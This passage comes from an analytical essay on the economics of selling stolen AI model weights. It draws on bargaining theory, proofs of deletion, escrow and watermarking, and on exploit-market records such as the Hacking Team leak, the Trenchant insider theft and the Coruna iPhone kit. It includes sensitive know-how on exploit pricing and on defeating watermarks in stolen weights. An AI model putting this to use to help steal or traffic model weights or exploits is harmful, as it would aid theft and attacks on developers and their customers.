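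Other experiments have come closer to the theory. In Berlin, Güth and colleagues had 72 participants play a two-round market forty times. Sellers lowered their prices in the second round, and buyers who lost less by waiting turned down more profitable offers. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, suspected that a sense of fairness had distorted the earlier results, so they based their test on it. One player proposed a split of 100 chips to another. After each refusal, the chips lost 5% of their value and the same player proposed again, with no fixed end. Coase's logic predicts nearly equal payoffs at once, because each refusal suggests that the responder will accept nothing less. More than 92% of the final splits were within 10% of an equal division. When chips were worth three times as much to the proposer, responders earned 52% more than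 in a game with a single offer.

Buehler and colleagues came closest to testing what a binding promise is worth. They studied 1,410 buyer-seller pairings, each lasting up to ten periods. Every seller had to fix all his prices at the start in five pairings and could change them as he went in the other five. In the sessions that tested selling rather than renting, when sellers could change their prices, 72% of the keen buyers turned down prices above what a less keen buyer would pay. Yet the sellers' profits were not significantly smaller than with fixed prices. With fixed prices, sellers could in theory have taken the whole gain, but they left about 30% of it to the buyers.

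In these experiments, buyers waited for lower prices and sellers lowered them, but the opening price didn't reliably collapse. A thief who can't commit himself may therefore lose less than Coase's argument suggests. However, none of the experiments included a buyer who was worse off when someone else also bought the good, and exclusivity matters most to such a buyer.

### A buyer who would rather not resell

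Suppose Ann wants the stolen file for her business, and two competitors, Bob and Carl, could use it too. If only one of them has the file, that person earns 12 from it. If two have it, they earn 5 each, and if all three do, they earn 3 each. For simplicity, someone without the file earns nothing.

Ann has the only copy and Bob asks to buy one. He will pay at most 5, which is what he would earn with two holders in the market. Ann's own earnings would fall from 12 to 5, so she needs at least 7, and no price suits both. Adding Carl as a second buyer doesn't help. If all three had the file, Ann and Bob would earn 6 between them and could get at most another 3 from Carl, for a total of 9, which is less than the 12 Ann earns alone. So Ann keeps the file to herself, even though she hasn't promised anything.

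Ali and colleagues credit two papers by Muto, from 1986 and 1990, with studying how the harm done by other holders deters a buyer from reselling. This effect can prevent the price collapse in the bargaining models, which assume that nobody minds who else has the file. If one holder earns more alone than two would earn together, a sole holder won't sell to a rival.

The restraint can disappear once a second person has the file. Suppose Bob has a copy and Carl offers Ann up to 3 for one. Her earnings would fall from 5 to 3, but Carl's payment could leave her ahead by as much as 1. Bob would also lose 2, but Ann doesn't bear that loss. Bob can make the same calculation, so each has a reason to sell before the other does, even though both would be better off if neither sold to Carl.

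The thief has no business that suffers when Bob and Carl get the file, so this restraint doesn't apply to him. After selling a copy to Ann, he can earn up to 6 more by selling one to each of them. Ann will pay up to 12 if she is sure he won't do this, but no more than 3 if she is sure he will. The exclusivity premium, which is the price of an exclusive sale divided by that of a non-exclusive one, could be as high as 4. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will keep his word, and doesn't mind the risk, she will pay up to 7.5. If she thinks the chance is one in ten, she will pay up to 3.9, and the premium falls to 1.3. A low premium may therefore mean that buyers don't care about exclusivity, or that they care a great deal but don't believe the seller.

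The thief could give himself a reason not to resell the file by taking a share of Ann's earnings instead of a fixed price. Selling to Bob and Carl too could bring him 6 but would cut Ann's earnings by 9, so he would lose money by reselling if his share were more than two thirds. But Ann would then have to report her earnings honestly to a criminal who can't check them, and the two would have to stay in contact for as long as she used the file.

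### Payment from people who receive nothing

When people fear what others might do with a good, a seller can also charge them for withholding it from those others. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) worked out how a seller should exploit this. They assume that the seller has a single item and can commit to any scheme he announces. They also assume that each potential buyer may suffer a loss if another buyer gets the item, and that the loss depends on which buyer gets it.

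In the seller's best scheme, he threatens each country that if it refuses to pay, the weapon will go to the rival it fears most. Each country will therefore pay up to the full loss it would suffer if that rival got the weapon, even if it receives nothing in return. When these losses are much larger than what the weapon is worth to anyone, the seller earns the most by collecting payments from every country and keeping the weapon.

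The scheme has one more possible outcome when the good is a file, because the seller can supply both buyers. Suppose two rival firms would each gain 1 from having the file and lose 3 if the other had it. The thief tells each firm that if it refuses his terms, its rival will get the file.

| What the thief offers | Each firm's highest payment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm gets the file | 3 and 3 | 6 |
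| One firm gets it | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| Both firms get it | 1 and 1 | 2 |

In the middle row, the firm that gets the file pays 1 to use it and 3 to keep it from the other firm. The other firm pays nothing because it will suffer the loss whatever it does. In the bottom row, each firm pays only for its own use because it knows its rival will have the file anyway.

The threat is easy to believe because the rival would gladly pay for the file. The thief has a much harder time convincing the firms that he will hold back once they have paid. The owner of a weapon could dismantle it in front of both parties, but a thief who has collected 6 for selling to nobody still has the file and can earn at least 2 more by selling to both. If the firms expect this, they won't pay him to hold back, and he ends up in the bottom row with a third of the money. The same problem arises when a thief demands money from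 a victim to delete stolen data, and some thieves have broken their promise to delete it.

### Judging a file before paying for it

So far, every buyer has known what the file is worth, but Arrow pointed out in 1962 that this is rarely possible with information. The buyer can't judge its value until he has it, and by then he no longer needs to pay. Once he has read all of a secret formula, he can't give it back as he could a used car after a test drive.

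Buyers can judge some files from a small sample. A few dozen records from a customer database of thousands show what kind of data it contains, while almost all of its value remains unsold. The sample has to be representative, but a seller who picks it himself will be tempted to choose the best records. An unreleased film is also fairly easy to sample, because a short clip shows that the film exists and nobody would pay much for the clip alone.

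Model weights are harder to sell by showing a sample, because a small part of the file is useless without the rest, and a buyer who looks at a few million of the numbers learns almost nothing about what the model can do. The seller could instead let the buyer ask the model questions. The buyer could then judge the answers but couldn't be sure the seller has the file, since the seller could be passing the questions to the developer's own paid service.

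Ali and colleagues mention two other proposed solutions to Arrow's problem. In a 1994 model by Anton and Yao, the seller reveals the idea first and commits to selling it to the buyer's competitors if the buyer uses it without paying. The buyer pays to keep the idea from them. This would suit a thief, but the buyer has good reason to wonder whether the thief, who could easily supply those competitors, will do so even after being paid. In Hörner and Skrzypacz (2014), the seller releases the information gradually and collects a payment at each step, so that neither side risks everything at once.

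Inspecting a file can show a buyer what it contains but not how many other copies exist, because every copy is identical. Inspection also undermines exclusivity when the seller has to reveal valuable material, since anyone who looks and then declines to buy keeps what they have seen.

### Why nobody can prove that a copy is gone

A suspicious buyer might ask the thief to delete his copy and prove it, but no message can prove that a seller has deleted every copy of an ordinary digital file. Whatever proof the buyer demands, whether a video of a drive being shredded or the answer to a mathematical puzzle, an honest seller must be able to produce it by following some set of steps. A dishonest seller can copy the file to another drive first and then follow the same steps, so the buyer receives the same proof from both.

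The argument relies only on the seller having been able to copy the file earlier without leaving a trace the buyer can see, and better cryptography doesn't change that. The seller can prove something narrower, such as that a particular device has overwritten its memory, but the proof covers only that device. If the buyer knows exactly how much the device can store, he can send it that much random data and ask for all of it back. Holding that data leaves the device no room for anything else.

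Quantum physics allows proof of deletion, but only for information encoded in quantum states from the start. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) describes a scheme in which the sender of an encrypted message can later ask for proof that the recipient has given up any chance of reading it.

The scheme relies on the fact that a particle of light can carry a bit in either of two ways, and measuring it in one way destroys a bit carried in the other. The sender prepares a long series of particles, some carrying the bits that lock the message and others carrying random check bits. The recipient doesn't know which are which. To delete the message, he measures every particle in the way that reads the check bits correctly, which destroys the bits that lock the message, and sends back the results. If he had tried to read the message first, he would have destroyed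 check bits too and would have to guess them. He would get about half of those guesses wrong, and the sender, who knows the check bits, would notice. The recipient can't copy the particles beforehand because quantum mechanics forbids perfectly copying an unknown state.

Once the sender has accepted the results, the recipient can't recover the message even if he later gets the key, because he never held the message in ordinary form. A thief who has taken model weights from a developer's servers has had them in ordinary form from the start, and so has the developer. If the thief encoded the weights in particles and then destroyed the particles, he would prove only that he had destroyed one encoding.

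The scheme doesn't help with the buyer's promise either. A buyer has to decrypt the model to run it, and can then copy it like any other file. The scheme can show that someone gave up a file without ever reading it, but nobody would pay for weights they could never read.

### What escrow and hidden marks can do

Escrow secures delivery because the agent holding the money can check that the file has arrived. The agent has no way to confirm that the seller has deleted the remaining copies, however, and would have to watch for a repeat sale for as long as the file had value.

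The agent could hold the money for longer. Suppose Ann pays the full 12 for exclusivity, and the agent will return it to her if the file turns up elsewhere. The thief stands to gain up to 6 from repeat sales to Bob and Carl, so the arrangement deters him only if such sales are discovered more than half the time. If they are discovered one time in ten, he would need to have more than 60 at stake, which is five times the most Ann would pay. He would also have to wait for his money, which a thief who fears arrest may refuse to do.

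Ann could also cheat by secretly giving the file to Bob and Carl. Her earnings would fall from 12 to 3, but she would get 12 back from the agent, leaving her 3 better off. She would gain even more by charging them, or by staging a leak that never reaches a competitor. The agent can see that a copy has turned up but can't tell whether it came from Ann or the thief, because both had the same file.

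A seller can help trace leaks by hiding a different mark in each buyer's copy. The mark is a pattern of tiny changes, for instance in the last digits of some of the weights, that have no noticeable effect on how the model works. If a copy surfaces, the seller can tell from the pattern which buyer it came from. Lawful businesses use the same idea to trace leaked films and documents.

Two buyers can defeat the marks by comparing their copies and changing the places where they differ. Further training or rounding of the weights may also blur the pattern. If Bob uses the file only inside his own company, nobody else can examine his copy for a mark. A mark that the thief chose himself also proves little to an escrow agent, because the thief could put Ann's pattern into the copy he sells to Bob and then blame her. Cryptographers have designed schemes to prevent this, in which the buyer receives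 a marked copy and the seller never learns the complete mark. These schemes assume that buyer and seller can take the evidence to a judge whom both accept.

Even a mark that nobody could remove or forge would identify the source of a leak only after it happened. A film studio that traces a leak can sue, and the threat of a lawsuit may make people careful. A thief who traces a leak can refuse to deal with the buyer again or, at some risk to himself, expose the buyer, but he can't get the file back. And Ann can't use a mark in her own copy to control the thief's copy, which he had before she dealt with him.

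## Contracts and price lists from the exploit trade

Sellers of exploits also promise exclusivity, and they can break that promise as easily as a thief with a stolen file. Some of their prices became public in July 2015, when someone broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments, and published its email archive. Hacking Team bought zero-day exploits from outside suppliers, so the archive contained normally private offers, contracts and negotiations. Tsyrklevich went through the emails supplier by supplier in *Hacking Team* (2015).

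Sellers did not compete for Hacking Team's business, and many dealt only with governments. VUPEN, an established exploit developer and broker, told Hacking Team that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and weren't worth selling to its customers for $50,000. Hacking Team therefore relied mostly on small suppliers, and its emails contain little information about what the richest governments pay.

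### What sellers asked for exclusivity

Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, approached Hacking Team in October 2013. He sold it several exploits for Adobe's Flash Player on a non-exclusive basis, at $35,000 to $45,000 each. According to Tsyrklevich, he charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, which would be roughly $105,000 to $135,000.

The exploit broker Vulnerabilities Brokerage International (VBI) asked for a much smaller premium for exclusivity. In December 2014, Hacking Team began negotiating for VBI's Firefox exploit, mainly to adapt it for Tor Browser, an anonymity tool that shares Firefox's code. VBI wanted $105,000 for exclusive use, 25% more than the $84,000 it wanted for non-exclusive use.

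A seller who means to keep a promise of exclusivity gives up all his later sales. If he expects to sell n copies at a non-exclusive price p, he should refuse any exclusive price below np. At exactly np, the premium (the exclusive price divided by p) equals n. If Toropov set his price this way, his premium of 3 means he expected about three sales in total, including the one to Hacking Team. For the Firefox exploit, a premium of 1.25 means the seller expected one sale and a one-in-four chance of another.

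Tsyrklevich also took Toropov's high premium as a sign that he often resold his non-exclusive exploits. There are other hints that he had more customers. An exploit in the catalogue of another broker, Netragard, had the same description as one of his. He also offered Hacking Team an exploit for Microsoft's Silverlight, which it didn't buy. The security company Kaspersky later found that exploit and, SC Magazine reported, thought somebody was probably already using it.

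The calculation assumes that every copy sells for the same price. If each further sale brought in 20% less than the one before, Toropov would need about four sales to earn three times his first price. The calculation also gives only the minimum the seller should accept. He could ask for more if he thought a customer was desperate to shut out rivals, and the premium would then exceed the number of sales he expected.

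A seller who plans to sell again loses little by promising not to, so he would accept any price above the non-exclusive one. A buyer offered exclusivity for an extra 25% therefore can't tell whether the seller expects few other customers or plans to break the promise. Tsyrklevich reports nothing to suggest that VBI meant to cheat. Firefox exploits may have had fewer buyers than Flash exploits, though he cautions that this is hard to judge.

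Nobody in these records is known to have paid either exclusive price. Hacking Team bought from Toropov without exclusivity, and VBI sold the Firefox exploit to someone else because Hacking Team took so long over it. Tsyrklevich warns that sellers have an incentive to state high prices and that brokers never sell many of the exploits they offer. Haggling could also change a price more than exclusivity did. VBI cut its price for a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000, more than a third, while giving up exclusivity on the Firefox exploit would have saved Hacking Team a fifth.

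Part of the premium for exclusivity pays for longer secrecy, because an exploit with fewer users is likely to stay secret for longer. A buyer of weights wouldn't get this benefit. McKinney (2007), in *Vulnerability Bazaar*, called exclusivity of knowledge a key factor in a software flaw's value. Other users of an exploit can also attract investigators, as other users of stolen weights might. Kaspersky once believed it was tracking Hacking Team's own code, but the code came with some of VUPEN's exploits, and several of VUPEN's customers had used it.

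It also isn't always clear what an exclusive exploit includes. In March 2014 Netragard offered an exclusive Flash exploit for $215,000. It escaped from the browser's sandbox, the restricted area where the browser runs untrusted code, using a modified version of a separate exploit called HIGHWOOD. According to Netragard's catalogue entry, the sandbox escape alone had already sold for $120,000 without exclusivity. The buyer of the $215,000 package would have been its only customer, but the package might have stopped working if another customer's use of HIGHWOOD led to a patch.

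### Payments that stop when the flaw is patched

Buyers of exploits often pay in instalments. Under Netragard's contract with Hacking Team's American representative, the buyer paid for an exploit costing up to $40,000 in one sum after a month. It paid for more expensive exploits in three instalments of 50%, 25% and 25%. If the software's maker patched the flaw before the payments were complete, the buyer owed only a proportionate part. Toropov's sales to Hacking Team followed a similar pattern.

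| Exploit | Date of sale | Price | Monthly instalments | How the flaw came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP1 | October 2013 | $45,000 | $20,000, $15,000, $10,000 | Adobe patched it in April 2015 |
| FP2 | January 2014 | $40,000 | $20,000, $10,000, $10,000 | The email leak of July 2015 |
| FP3 | April 2015 | $39,000 | 60%, 20%, 20% | Adobe patched it within a month |
| FP4 | May 2015 | Free replacement for FP3 | None | The email leak of July 2015 |

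Tsyrklevich describes the instalments as a warranty, but they can also discourage a seller from selling the same exploit again. Brian Gorenc, who ran the Zero Day Initiative (a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws and reports them to software makers), told a San Francisco conference that brokers typically paid half at once, a quarter after 30 days if nobody had discovered the flaw, and the rest after another 30. According to The Register's *So you've got a zero-day*, brokers adopted this scheme to guard against "double dipping", where a researcher sells the same exploit twice. A second buyer attacks more targets, so more people have a chance to notice the exploit and report the flaw. If the software maker patches it before the instalments end, the seller loses the first buyer's remaining payments, even if that buyer never learns of the second sale.

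Withholding part of the payment deters a secret second sale more when the buyer still owes more. Suppose a seller gets $120,000 for an exclusive exploit, half of it on delivery, and that this is three times the non-exclusive price, so a second customer would pay $40,000. If she pays at once, the seller gains from the second sale unless her use adds more than 67 percentage points to the chance that he loses the outstanding $60,000. If she also pays half up front and stops paying after a patch, the threshold falls to 50 points.

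With a premium of only 1.25, the second customer pays $96,000, which is more than the first buyer still owes. If the second customer pays at once, the first buyer's instalments can't deter the seller. If she pays in instalments too, her use would have to add 89 percentage points to the risk to deter the seller.

Judging by Toropov's sales, flaws don't usually come to light that fast. FP1 remained usable for almost eighteen months, although he had sold it without exclusivity and may have had several other customers. Hacking Team's last payment for it was due around the end of December 2013, more than fifteen months before the patch. A seller who had promised exclusivity on the same terms could have waited two months for the last payment, then sold the exploit again without risking any of the first buyer's payments.

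Honest sellers also lose money under these terms, because a software maker can find a flaw even if the seller has only one customer. Toropov had wanted full payment up front for FP3, with a replacement exploit if Adobe patched the flaw within two months. Hacking Team was wary of this new arrangement, and after a misunderstanding they went back to instalments. When Adobe patched FP3, Toropov supplied FP4 for free. He could offer this kind of warranty because he had other exploits, but a thief with one stolen file has nothing to replace it with.

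A patch can't disable stolen model weights the way it can disable an exploit. The developer can repair or withdraw its own model, but it can't change the numbers in a stolen copy. A second holder can run the model on their own hardware without attacking anyone, so there may be no victim to notice. If the first buyer agreed to pay for as long as the file kept working, they would owe every instalment even if the thief sold more copies. A newer model might make the stolen one less valuable, but that wouldn't depend on how many copies the thief had sold.

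When the emails leaked, the exploits in them stopped being secret for every holder at once. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reported that criminals soon added a leaked Flash exploit to their exploit kits, ready-made packages for attacking computers, and that one kit was spreading ransomware. Adobe learned of FP2 only because of the leak. If someone published stolen weights, the thief could no longer sell them for much, but every existing copy would run as well as before.

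An exploit seller can cause this loss of value on purpose. Hacking Team's chief technology officer claimed that VUPEN "burned" its vulnerabilities, presumably unsold ones, after a set period to move the market. If that is true, VUPEN was making its goods less durable, as Coase suggested a monopolist might.

### Two ambiguous listings

In December 2013 Hacking Team began negotiating with VBI to buy exclusive rights to VBI-13-013, the Windows exploit whose price fell from $150,000 to $95,000. They agreed on two weeks of testing, with half the money up front and the rest in four monthly payments. VBI's later catalogue updates still listed the exploit as available.

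Tsyrklevich thinks Hacking Team probably never bought the exploit, so what looks like a broken promise probably wasn't one. The emails about it stop before testing began and don't seem to resume. VBI also usually told customers when it had sold an exploit or could no longer offer it. In *Vulnerabilities Brokerage International's zero-day portfolio*, Tsyrklevich (2015) thought the broker's October 2014 catalogue was part of the most complete list of past and present zero-day exploits ever to become public. A customer who received these catalogues could notice if an exploit he had bought exclusively was still on offer, but not if the broker removed it from the catalogue and then sold it privately.

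An abandoned negotiation is easy to mistake for a sale. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation made with AI research agents, lists VBI-13-013 as a completed purchase at $95,000. Its only source for this is Tsyrklevich, who gives reasons to think no purchase took place.

In April 2014, after Toropov had sold two Flash exploits directly to Hacking Team, a Flash exploit resembling his appeared in Netragard's catalogue. Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program* (2010) required researchers to sell exclusively and hand over all rights. If the listed exploit was one of those two and the 2010 rules still applied, someone had broken them. But Netragard may have changed its terms by then, and Toropov had several Flash exploits, at least two of them very similar, so a matching description isn't enough to show that he sold the same exploit twice.

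### Charlie Miller's two sales

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes the trade from the seller's side. Charlie Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency for five years, found a flaw in a common Linux program in 2005. After a long dispute with the agency over whether the flaw was classified, he asked a friend's company to offer it to government buyers in return for a 10% commission. One organisation offered $10,000. Another agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux.

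Miller handed over the exploit before he was paid. Two weeks later the buyer was still testing it, and Miller was getting nervous. He posted a cryptographic hash of the exploit, a short fingerprint computed from the file, on a public mailing list. The hash would let him prove later that he had the exploit on that date, though it couldn't stop the buyer from using it. He then accepted $50,000 with no conditions, and the cheque arrived in September 2006. Miller believed the sale happened only because of his personal contacts, which gave the buyer some confidence that he wouldn't resell the exploit.

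In January 2007 an acquaintance asked Miller to help sell a PowerPoint exploit. Miller received offers as low as $5,000 and agreed on $12,000 with a foreign security company, which wanted to speak to mutual contacts. Before they could complete the sale, he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw.

Miller explained that researchers who sold all their rights got the highest prices, but that buyers had no way to ensure exclusivity. A researcher can destroy every file and still remember the flaw, so he can only agree not to share it. A thief can't memorise the billions of numbers in a stolen model, so he could give it up by deleting every copy, but the buyer couldn't check that he had.

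A contract could require the researcher to refund the buyer if he revealed the flaw. Miller thought it could be extremely hard to prove that the researcher had sold it to someone else or had reported it to the software's maker under another name. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought flaws, said of this risk, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

Miller saw one threat that might keep buyers honest. If a buyer took an exploit without paying, the researcher could publish the flaw and make the exploit worthless to both of them. A buyer who discovered a repeat sale could similarly report the flaw to the software's maker. He would lose his own exploit, but the seller could no longer sell it to anyone else.

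Miller had trouble finding buyers and had almost no prices to go by. Some years later, Schneier wrote in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that the market had matured substantially, with start-ups and large defence contractors now buying. That made exploits easier to sell, but it didn't make a promise of exclusivity any safer for the buyer, because a seller with more potential customers has more to gain from breaking it.

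### Sellers who made what they sold

Toropov and Miller sold flaws they had found themselves, so they could deal under their own names, and no owner was searching for them to recover stolen property. Toropov had reported dozens of flaws to programmes like the Zero Day Initiative, so a buyer could look up his earlier work. He sold Hacking Team three exploits in eighteen months and expected to sell more, so he would have lost a good customer if it had caught him cheating. Netragard asked researchers for proof of identity and signed contracts with them.

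Hacking Team could also hire a researcher instead of buying his exploits one at a time. The researcher Eugene Ching had founded a Singapore company, Qavar, and Hacking Team paid it 80,000 Singapore dollars (about US$60,000) for a year's work. The contract barred Ching from competing for three years. A buyer of stolen weights gains little by hiring the thief, because the thief didn't make the model and usually can't make the next one.

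A careful buyer should pay less for a promise of exclusivity from an anonymous thief with one file than from a seller with a reputation to protect. The Hacking Team emails and Miller's account don't show how much less, because neither contains a sale by such a thief. They also don't show how often sellers with reputations to protect kept their promises.

Even a registered company doesn't always keep to the limits it announces. In 2010 Netragard said it sold exploits only to US-based clients and never to foreign entities. According to Tsyrklevich, it later sold to Hacking Team through an American intermediary, knowing who the real customer was, and by March 2015 it was willing to deal with the Italian company directly. The sale didn't breach exclusivity, but a researcher who had relied on Netragard's statement would have been wrong about who might get his exploit.

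### What brokers' price lists mean by exclusive

Several brokers publish the prices they will pay for exploits, and some ask for exclusivity. In 2019 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $100,000 to $3 million for "full-chain, previously unreported, exclusive capabilities", according to Cyber Defense Magazine. A full chain is a set of exploits that together take over a device. In 2024 Crowdfense offered $10,000 to $9 million, again for exclusive capabilities, according to SecurityWeek.

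The researcher promises exclusivity to the broker, but the broker's clients don't necessarily get it. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which surveyed price lists as of early 2026, notes that Crowdfense resells exploits to a group of institutional clients. ForkLog reported that Zerodium, founded in 2015, also resold exploits to a small circle of vetted clients. Netragard required exclusivity from researchers in 2010, but in 2014 it was offering its clients at least three exploits without exclusivity.

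A broker who buys an exploit exclusively can be its only seller, like the middleman in Manea's model, who pays more because his clients can't reach the original source. Netragard protected that position by keeping its researchers' names secret and forbidding clients to recruit them until a year after the contract ended. A middleman who insists on being a thief's only customer may likewise be planning to sell many copies.

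Public price lists have changed considerably since the Hacking Team leak. TrendAI now includes Zerodium only as a historical reference, with a top price of $2.5 million. ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline to richer competitors and to faster updates by Apple and Google, which shortened the life of exploits. Crowdfense listed $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit that needs no action by the victim, but only $100,000 for a flaw in a Cisco or Fortinet device. In March 2025, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for a full exploit chain against the messaging service Telegram, according to SecurityWeek. The United States sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, after it acquired eight exploits from an executive at an American defence contractor.

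None of these lists gives both an exclusive and a non-exclusive price for the same exploit, so they can't be used to calculate an exclusivity premium. TrendAI compares Crowdfense's prices with the prizes at the Zero Day Initiative's hacking contests, where the organisers report every flaw to the product's maker. Crowdfense offers roughly 20 to 40 times as much for mobile exploits. TrendAI attributes the difference to secrecy, which keeps the flaw unpatched and the exploit usable. Several clients can benefit from that secrecy at once, as long as none of them lets the maker find out.

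## Court and forensic records of exploits that reached further users

Contracts and price lists rarely show who ended up with an exploit, but two recent cases provide some evidence. In one, American prosecutors traced stolen exploits to a Russian broker, and the US Treasury said the broker had resold them. In the other, Google found three different attackers using the same collection of iPhone exploits.

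### An insider and his Russian buyer

Peter Williams, an Australian, was an executive at Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits and other hacking tools. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero. Trenchant had meant to sell the components only to the US government and select allies. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

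Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet, but Williams had "super user" access and could see everything on it. He copied the tools to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Sydney and Washington. He then moved them to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or Trenchant, and sent them to the buyer.

Williams signed a separate written contract for each of the eight tools, using the name John Taylor. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, journalist Kim Zetter's account in Zero Day, based largely on court documents, gives the prices of three of them.

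| Tool | Date of contract | Price | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | April 2022 | $240,000 | Further payments once the buyer confirmed that it worked, and for updates |
| Item 2 | December 2023 | $2 million | An upfront payment, with more for updates or support |
| Item 8 | June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 first, then two payments of $100,000 |

The split for Item 8 was 60%, 20% and 20%, the same as for one of the Flash exploits that Toropov sold to Hacking Team. The price of Item 2 was in line with a bounty that Operation Zero had advertised publicly, so the anonymous "John Taylor" doesn't seem to have accepted a lower headline price than other sellers.

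The contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, but the US Attorney's Office says he received $1.3 million. That is less than he was promised for Item 2 alone.

The loss to Trenchant is harder to establish. A US Department of Justice release says Williams admitted costing the company $35 million. Zero Day traces this figure to an interview in which he told the FBI that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about that much. It also reports that prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, but in May 2026 the court set it at $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay. Trenchant gave the court its evidence under seal, so outsiders can't check the $35 million or the $10 million figure.

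Even the lower figure is several times what Williams received. But Trenchant may have lost years of revenue from several governments, while Operation Zero was buying one copy from a stranger, so the difference should not be treated as the price of lost exclusivity.

Trenchant's customers lost their exclusivity even though the company hadn't broken its promise. They didn't find out quickly, either. The FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, two and a half years after Williams first contacted Operation Zero. The company then let Williams, the thief, oversee its internal investigation, so the investigation gave customers little protection. Trenchant fired one of his subordinates, who denies leaking anything, and Williams went on selling.

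### What the buyer paid for after delivery

Every contract promised Williams more money for updates or support after the sale. In one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025).

When a patch or other update breaks an exploit, the seller can sometimes get it working again. Netragard's contract let a buyer stop paying after a patch, whereas a buyer with a support contract can have the exploit repaired.

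Someone who copies the exploit doesn't get the supplier's support with it. Suppose an exploit is worth 50 a month to its user and a patch stops it after six months. Someone who has only the file gets 300 from it. Someone whose supplier repairs it immediately gets 600 over a full year, provided the repair lasts. The additional 300 depends on work the supplier hasn't done yet, and he can refuse to do it for anyone who doesn't pay, even though he can't keep them from having the file.

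Once delivered, an update is also a file, so Operation Zero could pass it on to its clients as it could the original. But a client who wanted the next update would still need Operation Zero, which would still need Williams. A broker with a continuing source therefore has an advantage over someone who only resells an old copy.

A customer who pays for support gets a better product than a second-hand buyer, but support doesn't make the sale exclusive, because the supplier can support several customers at once. A single repair may serve all of them, which makes further sales even more attractive to him.

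Williams was better placed than most thieves to provide support because he still worked for the company that made the tools and, according to Zero Day, may have written some of the code himself. A thief who had broken into the network once would have only the version he took, and might not understand it well enough to repair it. But it isn't clear how much support Williams provided. The court documents describe the money he received as upfront payments and don't show whether he was ever paid for an update.

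His contracts with Operation Zero became evidence for the FBI. As with Toropov and Hacking Team, the prospect of further deals probably kept both sides to the arrangement. The reported terms cover prices, staged payments and support but not exclusivity, and prosecutors described only one buyer.

### Where the stolen tools went next

On the day of the sentencing, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The US Department of the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale of U.S. Government Cyber Tools* (2026), is the most direct official statement that the tools were resold. As quoted by MeriTalk, it says that Operation Zero sold them "to at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury didn't name that user, and Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* notes that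 the number of tools resold is also unknown.

Some evidence of this predates the Treasury's statement. Williams told the FBI that he had recognised code he "wrote and sold" to Operation Zero being used by a South Korean broker. He nevertheless sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. After the FBI's warning in October 2024, Trenchant also confirmed through an internal investigation that a vendor outside the United States was selling a component of one of Trenchant's products.

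These three reports may all describe the same buyer. The South Korean broker could be both the Treasury's "unauthorized user" and the vendor that Trenchant found. Or the vendor could have been Operation Zero, in which case Trenchant's discovery would be evidence of the theft but not of a resale. The public record therefore supports the existence of at least one further holder, but doesn't establish that there were three.

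Williams is credible when he says the South Korean broker had his code, because he knew the code well and the admission made his later sales look worse. He is less reliable on how the broker got it. The Treasury says Operation Zero sold the tools, but it said so in a sanctions announcement and didn't publish the evidence. If Operation Zero was the broker's source, the sale would have fit its stated policy of selling only to customers from non-NATO countries, since South Korea isn't a NATO member. The Treasury noted that policy in a passage quoted in The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026).

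Operation Zero publicly advertises itself as a reseller with various customers, including the Russian government, so Williams had every reason to expect a resale. The exploits could therefore reach further users without anyone breaking a promise. In court, his lawyer argued that the broker also had commercial clients, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the Russian government would get the tools. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2025) charged him with knowing that the tools would go to a buyer in Russia, which doesn't require knowing who that buyer's clients were.

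Resale may have exposed Williams, because the FBI's first reported warning to Trenchant was about code held by a foreign broker. But the public documents don't show what first alerted the FBI.

Sanctions can't undo a resale either. They freeze any property Operation Zero has within American jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from dealing with the company. According to Baker McKenzie, this was the first enforcement action under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law aimed at people who take part in or benefit from serious theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions also covered Special Technology Services, a company Zelenyuk had set up in the United Arab Emirates, and Advance Security Solutions, another exploit broker. The sanctions may make it harder for these companies to find customers and collect payment, but anyone who already has the tools can keep using them.

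### Three users of the same iPhone exploits

In March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit for breaking into iPhones that its developers had apparently named Coruna. The kit contained 23 exploits in five full chains. It worked on versions of iOS from 13.0, released in September 2019, to 17.2.1, released in December 2023. Google came across it three times in 2025.

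| When | Who used it | Against whom | What Google recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | A small number of chosen targets | Parts of one exploit chain |
| Summer | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users visiting hacked Ukrainian websites | Three exploits for the iPhone's browser engine |
| End of the year | UNC6691, a financially motivated group operating from China | iPhone users anywhere who visited fake finance websites | The complete kit |

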